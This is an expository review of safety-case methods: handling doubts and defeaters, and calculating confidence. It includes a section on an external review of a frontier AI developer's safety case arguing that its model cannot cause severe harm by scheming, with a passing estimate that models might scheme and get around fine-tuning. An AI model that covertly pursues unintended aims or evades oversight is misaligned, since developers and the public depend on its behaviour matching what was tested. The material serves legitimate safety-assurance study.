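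Residual doubts need a justification too. Assessors consider how likely each doubt is to be right and how bad the consequences could be, and then grade it:

- **Significant:** the doubt alone poses too much risk. It cannot stay as a residual doubt, and the developers must eliminate or reduce it.
- **Minor:** one such doubt is tolerable, but many together might not be. If a tool cannot decide whether some warnings about the code are real, people have to review them and may make mistakes. Ten such warnings might be acceptable and a hundred not.
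- **Manageable:** the developers have kept the number and combined severity of a class of minor doubts below the threshold.
- **Negligible:** even many doubts of this kind together pose too little risk to matter, as with a tool's complaints about programming style.

Only manageable and negligible doubts may remain at the end. The grades account for small doubts adding up, which a reviewer could miss by considering each one separately. The grades still depend on expert estimates, and Bloomfield and Rushby admit that some consequences are hard to estimate. For example, if a reviewer wrongly dismisses a warning about the code, the underlying fault could have almost any effect.

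### Arguing that a system is safe, or that it is not unsafe

Goodenough and colleagues at the SEI build confidence entirely by eliminating doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby use doubts to test an argument but want the finished case to give positive reasons why the system is safe. Their software supports both approaches. An author can attach the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" to the top claim, list the ways in which it might be unsafe, and refute each one.

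In classical logic the results are equivalent, since a system that is not unsafe is safe. The case for the positive form is that it explains what makes the system safe. A reader who knows that a backup valve opens when the pressure rises can work out what would happen if somebody removed the valve. A list of refuted objections may never explain this, but the argument for using the negative form is that it guards against confirmation bias, as BlackBerry QNX's experience suggests.

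The two forms are similar. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that an argument over hazards amounts to a claim that nobody knows of any circumstances in which the system is unsafe. It needs a complete list of hazards, just as the negative argument needs a complete list of reasons why the system might be unsafe, and neither form supplies that list. A positive case with a determined search for defeaters seems the better choice because it keeps the explanation and still makes people look for faults, but no experiment has compared the two.

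Bloomfield and Rushby would judge the search for defeaters as engineers judge hazard analysis, by the method's track record and the care people took in applying it. They also decline to judge it by counting resolved defeaters.

### Who decides that no credible doubt remains?

Indefeasibility is a demanding and odd standard because it concerns information that nobody has yet. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case loses indefeasibility when there may be doubts that people do not know about. Taken literally, that rules out every safety case. Limiting the standard to what is "credible" makes it usable, but somebody has to decide what is credible.

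The assessors decide whether a safety case is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to finish with a signed-off judgement, called a sentencing statement, on whether the system is adequately safe. The assessors would state that they understand the system and the decision, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, have actively explored doubts, and have identified what evidence could prove the claim wrong. The last item is the most useful because it commits them in advance, so they cannot easily explain such evidence away if it later appears.

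Assurance 2.0's standard for soundness is hard to test against experience. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes to a company that ignored established safety requirements and a regulator that supervised it weakly. They conclude that their methods cannot work without a genuine safety culture. They may be right about Boeing, but if every accident is attributed to a failure to apply the standard properly, accidents can never be evidence against the standard itself.

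An aircraft maker can cite theories of testing that specialists have examined for decades, and investigators have learned from years of accidents what to doubt. Developers of a new kind of system have neither the theories nor the accident history, so they have less basis for dismissing an unexamined doubt as not credible. They can narrow the claim to a limited use under close supervision, which leaves fewer doubts to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons after the fact for trusting a system based on machine learning, because it may lack the kind of design that could supply them.

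### A review of a frontier AI safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model was incapable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. It argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have them.

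In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) used Assurance 2.0 to examine the case. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. Each first read the case alone and noted any concerns. The team then checked the case's scope and structure. Two members searched every element of the argument for defeaters, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Others weighed the evidence, and the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the case does not justify deployment.

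The top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was much broader than the argument, which concerned only scheming. DeepMind also did not define "severe harm". The argument had no sideclaims to justify its steps. Evidence supported claims directly, with no explanation of why good test results would carry over to real use. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research.

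The review lists twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted. Some concern the tests. The human scores used for comparison were few and noisy, one pass mark seemed arbitrary, and the tests mostly examined the model alone rather than the whole system that staff would use. DeepMind had said its case would hold in the near future despite the problems it knew about. Barrett and colleagues took this to mean that DeepMind accepted those problems as residual risks, but they found no estimate of the risks and no reason for accepting them.

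One premise was that people under normal supervision cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. This is a fair counterexample to the premise as written. Their other example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion in losses.

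The reviewers found moderate support for the measured claim, that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tests of stealth, and only weak support for the useful claim, that it would lack such stealth in deployment. They gave these verdicts in words rather than as probabilities, because probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them think harder about it, but that the results were "not directly useful".

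The team did not go on to assess confidence in the top claim. In Assurance 2.0, this step comes after the argument is sound and its defeaters are dealt with, when it has most value. Neither condition was met here. Nobody had properly defined the claim, so a probability for it would have meant very little.

The method's contribution is harder to judge. The reviewers raised many of the concerns in the first unstructured reading, although they had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before. Those with more experience of AI and safety assurance spotted problems more easily. Bloomfield helped invent the method and write the review, so this was not an independent trial. Missing sideclaims are faults under the rules of Assurance 2.0, but a careful reader might have found the undefined top claim, which is a fault under any method, without using one.

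### Keeping a record of each doubt

DeepMind listed known problems without recording why it could live with them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form that would leave an obvious blank in such a case. They reviewed 46 papers on safety cases and related kinds of documentation and drew from them 16 things that a record of a defeater should contain. The form groups these under six questions:

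- What part of the case does the defeater challenge, and how did people find it?
- Why does it matter, what does it assume, and how serious is it?
- Who raised or reviewed it, and what expertise or tools did they use?
- When does it arise, and how often?
- Where in the system and its surroundings does it apply?
- How will people reduce or monitor it, how well should that work, and what risk remains?

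The card also has a version number, a status such as open, mitigated or residual, and space for comments and disagreements. People who take over a system can see why their predecessors dismissed a doubt, and reopen it if the reason no longer holds.

Gohar and colleagues tried the form on a small drone and on a molecular program, in which strands of DNA carry out logical operations. The drone combines radar, a camera and radio signals to detect other aircraft. When their readings conflict, the drone may alternate between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The original argument relied on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable, but according to the card, badly calibrated sensors can make errors worse when the system combines their readings.

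The same card shows that a complete form can still contain a weak answer. It lists radar clutter as one cause of the problem, but the proposed remedy only stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. A reviewer can see the mismatch because the cause and the remedy are on one page.

The team has published twelve more cards covering seven systems, but has not yet studied how other people use them or whether they help reviewers find more faults. A card can improve the record of a doubt only if someone is willing to raise it, and Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which developers document harmless doubts thoroughly and leave out serious ones.

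## Can confidence in a safety case be calculated as a probability?

Researchers have proposed ways to calculate confidence since the 1990s. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve of them for NASA, and a journal version followed in 2017. Broadly, in most of these methods, an analyst gives a number to each piece of evidence, and formulas combine the numbers step by step into one for the top claim. Five of the twelve use Bayesian networks, which model how the probability of each statement depends on others. Six use Dempster-Shafer theory or a relative of it, which lets an analyst leave some belief uncommitted instead of dividing it all between true and false. The last uses weighted averages.

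Many inventors had supported their method with a single worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway reproduced these examples where they could, then varied them while keeping the inventors' rules and weights, so that nobody could blame an implausible result on misuse of the method. They got implausible results from nine of the twelve methods. The other three had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce or usefully vary.

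Most often, strong evidence in one place hid a serious problem in another. One Dempster-Shafer method gave a score of 0.801 to the claim that a system's 21 hazards were under control. When the evidence about one hazard instead strongly contradicted the claim, the score fell only to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079.

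Other methods failed in their own ways:

- One gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% sure that the hazard analysis was complete. Cutting the 85% to 0.1% lowered the result only to 86.4%.
- One modelled how often failures happen separately from how severe they are. It could not distinguish a system whose worst failures are rare from one whose worst failures are common, although the second posed about a million times the risk.
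- One rated hazard logs by questionnaire and asked whether there was information on the competence of the staff. A long record of incompetence is information, so a log written by one hopeless engineer and checked by another could earn very high confidence.

Only two of the twelve methods came with any data on how well they worked. In an experiment with 31 master's students, one method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as the students' own judgements varied when they repeated the task. However, the experimenters had used the same data to set the method's parameters. In a survey about the other method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this is only evidence of their opinion.

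Graydon and Holloway argue that nobody has shown that ordinary safety analysts get trustworthy answers with these methods, and that until somebody does, the results should not be used to decide whether a critical system goes into service. They do not dispute the underlying probability theory. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents.

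### Two simple rules and why their authors dropped them

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two rules. Write c for confidence in a subclaim, expressed as a probability, and d for doubt, which is 1 − c. The product rule multiplies the confidences:

confidence in parent = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

This assumes that the subclaims are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule needs no such assumption and gives the lowest confidence consistent with the inputs:

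doubt in parent ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

Both rules treat every extra subclaim as one more thing that could be wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied them to a small part of an argument with seven uncertain elements. To reach 95% confidence in its conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each element under either rule. With 500 such elements, they would need about 99.99%. A team that breaks its argument into more careful steps can therefore get a lower score than a team that skips them.

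In their report of 29 December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They write that the calculated confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on the argument. They still find the rules useful for special cases and for drawing attention to weak subclaims.

### Choosing a formula by how the subclaims relate

The replacement starts from the scenarios in which a claim would be false. Each scenario has a probability, and each subclaim eliminates some of them. The right formula depends on how much the eliminated scenarios overlap.

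- Diverse subclaims support the same parent by different routes, as when both testing and static analysis indicate that a program has no unreachable code. If they eliminate scenarios independently, the remaining doubt is the product of their doubts.
- Partitioned subclaims each cover a separate part of the risk, such as one hazard. Confidence in the parent is their average, weighted by each part's share of the risk.
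- A contained subclaim eliminates only scenarios that another subclaim also eliminates, so it adds nothing. The parent gets the highest single confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for this case except as a cautious estimate when nobody can show that diverse subclaims are independent.
- Cumulative subclaims each depend on the success of the ones before. Assessors multiply the first confidence by the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

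Assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim. They may also lower the figure to allow for doubt about the inference itself. If the subclaims depend on each other in more complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest building a Bayesian network by hand for that step.

They compare the formulas on a block with three subclaims, in which confidence is 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Rule | When it applies | Calculation | Result |
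|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | Any relationship, as a lower limit | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product | Independent subclaims, all required | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | Cumulative | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Plain average | Partitioned, equal shares of risk | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | Partitioned, shares of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
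| Highest confidence | Contained | Largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Product of doubts | Diverse and independent | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

The inputs do not mean the same thing in every row. In the two averages, each number is confidence about one part of the risk only. The conditional chain replaces the second and third numbers with new ones, 0.89 and 0.95, for confidence in each subclaim given the earlier ones. (The published calculation for the weighted average also swaps 0.85 and 0.8, which would give 0.86 instead of the stated 0.865.)

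Even so, the result depends heavily on the choice of formula. The remaining doubt is 45% under the first rule and 0.3% under the last, a factor of 150. Assessors may not know how far their subclaims overlap, so Bloomfield and Rushby advise them to try the alternatives and investigate further if the difference is significant. That is sensible, but it gives a range, which may be wide. Two diverse subclaims at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, but if their overlap is unknown, the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%.

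The weighted average can also be mistaken for the probability that the parent claim is true. Suppose an argument covers three situations, with 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in handling them is 90%, 95% and 80%. The weighted average is 90.5%. If the parent claim is that the system handles all three, its probability cannot exceed 80%, because the claim is false whenever the least certain part is false. The average is instead the probability that the system copes with whichever situation arises. It is reasonable to ask for either probability, but a decision-maker who sees "90.5% confidence" needs to know which one it is.

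### Do the new formulas escape the counterexamples?

Bloomfield and Rushby say their method is not susceptible to any of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. Their reply works best for the counterexample with an incomplete hazard analysis. They make the completeness of the analysis a sideclaim and multiply confidence in the other subclaims by confidence in completeness. If confidence in the other subclaims is 90%, the result is 76.5% when confidence in completeness is 85%, and 0.09% when it is 0.1%.

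Another objection concerns arbitrary divisions. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% have a plain average of 72.5%. If somebody splits the first into ten subclaims, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9% although nobody has learned anything. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because arguments usually divide naturally and smaller pieces of evidence would each earn less confidence. Their own weighted formula provides a better answer. If the first subclaim carries half the risk, each of its ten parts carries 5%:

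10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725

Splitting the argument now leaves the result unchanged, but only if the team sets the weights according to risk beforehand. The plain average is still open to the objection, and Bloomfield and Rushby use it in their software-testing example. They average 97% for passing the tests, 99% for a correct specification and 92% for a correct test oracle to get 96%, although these are not separate parts of the risk. They then use a Bayesian network because the three depend on each other.

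Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim can also make two methods together give less confidence than either alone. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is 0.5% and confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessors are only 90% sure of the sideclaim that the methods are diverse and independent, confidence drops to about 89.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby take this to show that diversity adds little when the sideclaim is doubtful.

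The formula makes a second source of evidence appear to reduce confidence, because it gives the parent claim no credit in the 10% of cases where the sideclaim is false. But if testing and static analysis overlap completely, the tests still support the claim at 95%. Counting that support gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim makes sense when a false sideclaim would remove all support for the parent claim, as a badly incomplete hazard list might, but it understates confidence when only the added benefit of diverse evidence is in doubt.

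The product of doubts can also be too low, because it can count the same confidence twice. Suppose engineers were already 80% sure that the program had no unreachable code, and the figures of 95% and 90% both include that initial belief. If the two kinds of evidence are otherwise independent, Bayes' theorem gives 97.7% confidence, not 99.5%, so the remaining doubt is more than four times the product.

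### How much rests on judging the argument sound first

The new formulas still allow the most serious counterexample, in which good evidence hides bad evidence. With nineteen equally weighted subclaims at 95% and one at 5%, the average is still 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors would never get as far as this calculation, because they must first judge the argument sound and would not accept the weak subclaim as true. They answer the objection about counter-evidence the same way, since people must resolve every defeater before they calculate anything.

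This is a reasonable procedural rule, but all the protection comes from the people who judged the argument sound. If they wrongly accept a weak subclaim and give it a high number, later calculations will not reveal the mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby do expect the numbers to show which subclaims were accepted with less certainty than others, which is useful if people look at the individual values and not just the total.

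They therefore give the calculation a modest role in helping a team compare two versions of an argument, find where confidence is low, or decide where to save money on a less critical system. Graydon and Holloway's demand for evidence is still unmet, because Bloomfield and Rushby support the new method with derivations and worked examples rather than trials by safety analysts.

### Putting numbers on a frontier AI safety case

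Barrett and colleagues applied the older rules to a hypothetical argument that an AI system poses no risk from new kinds of cyberattack. One claim is that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. It has three subclaims:

- monitoring detects the attack within one day (48% confidence);
- staff update the safety case within five days of detection (81%);
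- the developer takes the system offline within one day of the safety case failing (56%).

Multiplying the three gives about 22%. Including 80% confidence in the sideclaim that the steps follow each other without delay lowers the result to 17%. The sum-of-doubts rule gives zero. Barrett and colleagues chose the inputs for illustration, so these results are not findings about any real system.

Bloomfield and Rushby later reworked the example as a cumulative case and called the 22% exact, because each step is conditional on the one before. The 22% is the exact probability that the developer meets all three deadlines. But the parent claim sets only an overall limit of seven days, and Barrett and colleagues point out that a quick update could leave more time for the shutdown. The chance of meeting the overall deadline could therefore be higher than 22%.

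Real inputs would have to come from somebody's judgement. Barrett and colleagues tried the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They had no human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, and assigned them roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds to agree. On 100 forecasting questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the forecasting site Metaculus.

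The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters in a published safety case template were to be right. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, which was that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the estimates had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because outsiders can repeat the procedure and inspect it. They recommend that any probabilities in a safety case come from a credible, reproducible process, and expect human experts to take part for now. But reproducibility is only a first step because, as Graydon and Holloway observe, a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. Fifty copies of one model also have the same blind spots, whatever roles they are given, and good calibration on general news questions may not carry over to doubts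 about a safety case.

The numbers may be more useful for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues would start with any that threaten the logic of the argument, then take those that would force the widest changes if they proved right. They rank the rest by a score:

priority = (probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence from refuting it) / effort

A team can give each term its own weight. In the example, the defeater that attackers have gone undetected for weeks in the past scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6, or 1.38. The defeater that managers under pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8, or 0.85. The team should therefore look at detection first.

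With equal weights, the gain in confidence hardly affects the score, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. For the same effort, a defeater that is 90% likely to be right but barely matters (0.9 + 0.01) would outrank one that is 40% likely to be right and matters a lot (0.4 + 0.4). Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them would avoid this. The first two stages of the ranking need no probabilities and are probably the more valuable part.

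Barrett and colleagues conclude that the calculated values are suitable for comparisons and "what if" exercises but not as absolute measures of confidence. They also found that producing the estimates can improve a safety case.

### What practitioners use

Few people who write safety cases for a living use these calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 practitioners with an average of 16 years' experience in system assurance. Nine had worked on assurance cases for cars, and others came from defence, aviation, rail and other industries. Two analysts independently labelled the themes in each transcript, then discussed where their labels differed.

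All 19 relied on some form of review. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods and one had a positive one. The critics doubted that the results were trustworthy, that people could turn detailed evidence into single numbers, and that they could defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. Some thought that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number". The one supporter had found that experts could give useful probabilities for a Bayesian model.

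The effort of supplying the numbers was another barrier. One recent Dempster-Shafer method needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above them. An argument with about 500 elements, such as the one for CERN's collider, would need 1,500 to 2,000 numbers.

Diemert and colleagues recruited people from their own professional networks, and Diemert works for a consultancy that promotes eliminative argumentation, so the sample may include unusually many users of defeaters. None of the 13 critics clearly reported using a quantitative method on a real system. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners do not trust quantitative methods, but they cannot show how well those methods perform. Seventeen participants said that assessing confidence in general had helped their projects, and 16 thought it should be recommended or mandatory.

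### Keeping uncertainty separate from disbelief

A single probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is hardly any. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes the two cases by letting an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. An assessor might assign 0.6 to a claim being true and 0.1 to its being false, leaving 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the claim is then 0.6, and its plausibility, the most that belief could become, is 0.9. Bloomfield and Rushby think such methods may suit weighing evidence, but not the reasoning built on it. They object that using these methods means trying to judge logic, doubts and strength all at once, and that researchers have not agreed on a rule for combining the numbers.

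Subjective logic, a related approach, represents an opinion as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. An analyst can calculate all three from r observations in favour of a claim and s against:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Nine successes and one failure give a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.17. With 900 successes and 100 failures, belief is 0.90 and uncertainty is 0.002.

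*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a whole GSN diagram. Each goal, assumption and piece of evidence gets an opinion, and each link gets a rule for passing confidence upwards. The rule needs two further opinions, one on how far the conclusion holds if its support is true and one on how far it holds if the support is false. Bloomfield and Rushby leave out the second when they multiply by the sideclaim. Including it lets a conclusion keep some confidence after one support fails, but analysts have to supply another judgement for every link. They must still decide whether the items supporting a claim are independent, because the method uses different formulas for independent and overlapping evidence.

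In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Kelly, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) update the opinions while a system is running. In a simulation, a car's software looks for traffic cones at roadworks. It had found 2,334 of 2,440 cones in earlier tests, which gives belief of 0.956 and uncertainty of 0.0008 in the claim about its performance. The authors then add uncertainty by judgement, because the test data may not be good enough. As the simulated car drives, confidence rises while the share of missed cones stays below a limit and drops as soon as that share exceeds it. They avoid a standard Bayesian update because it could let a long record of success mask a new fault. The number is therefore more an alarm than an estimate of the probability that the claim is true.
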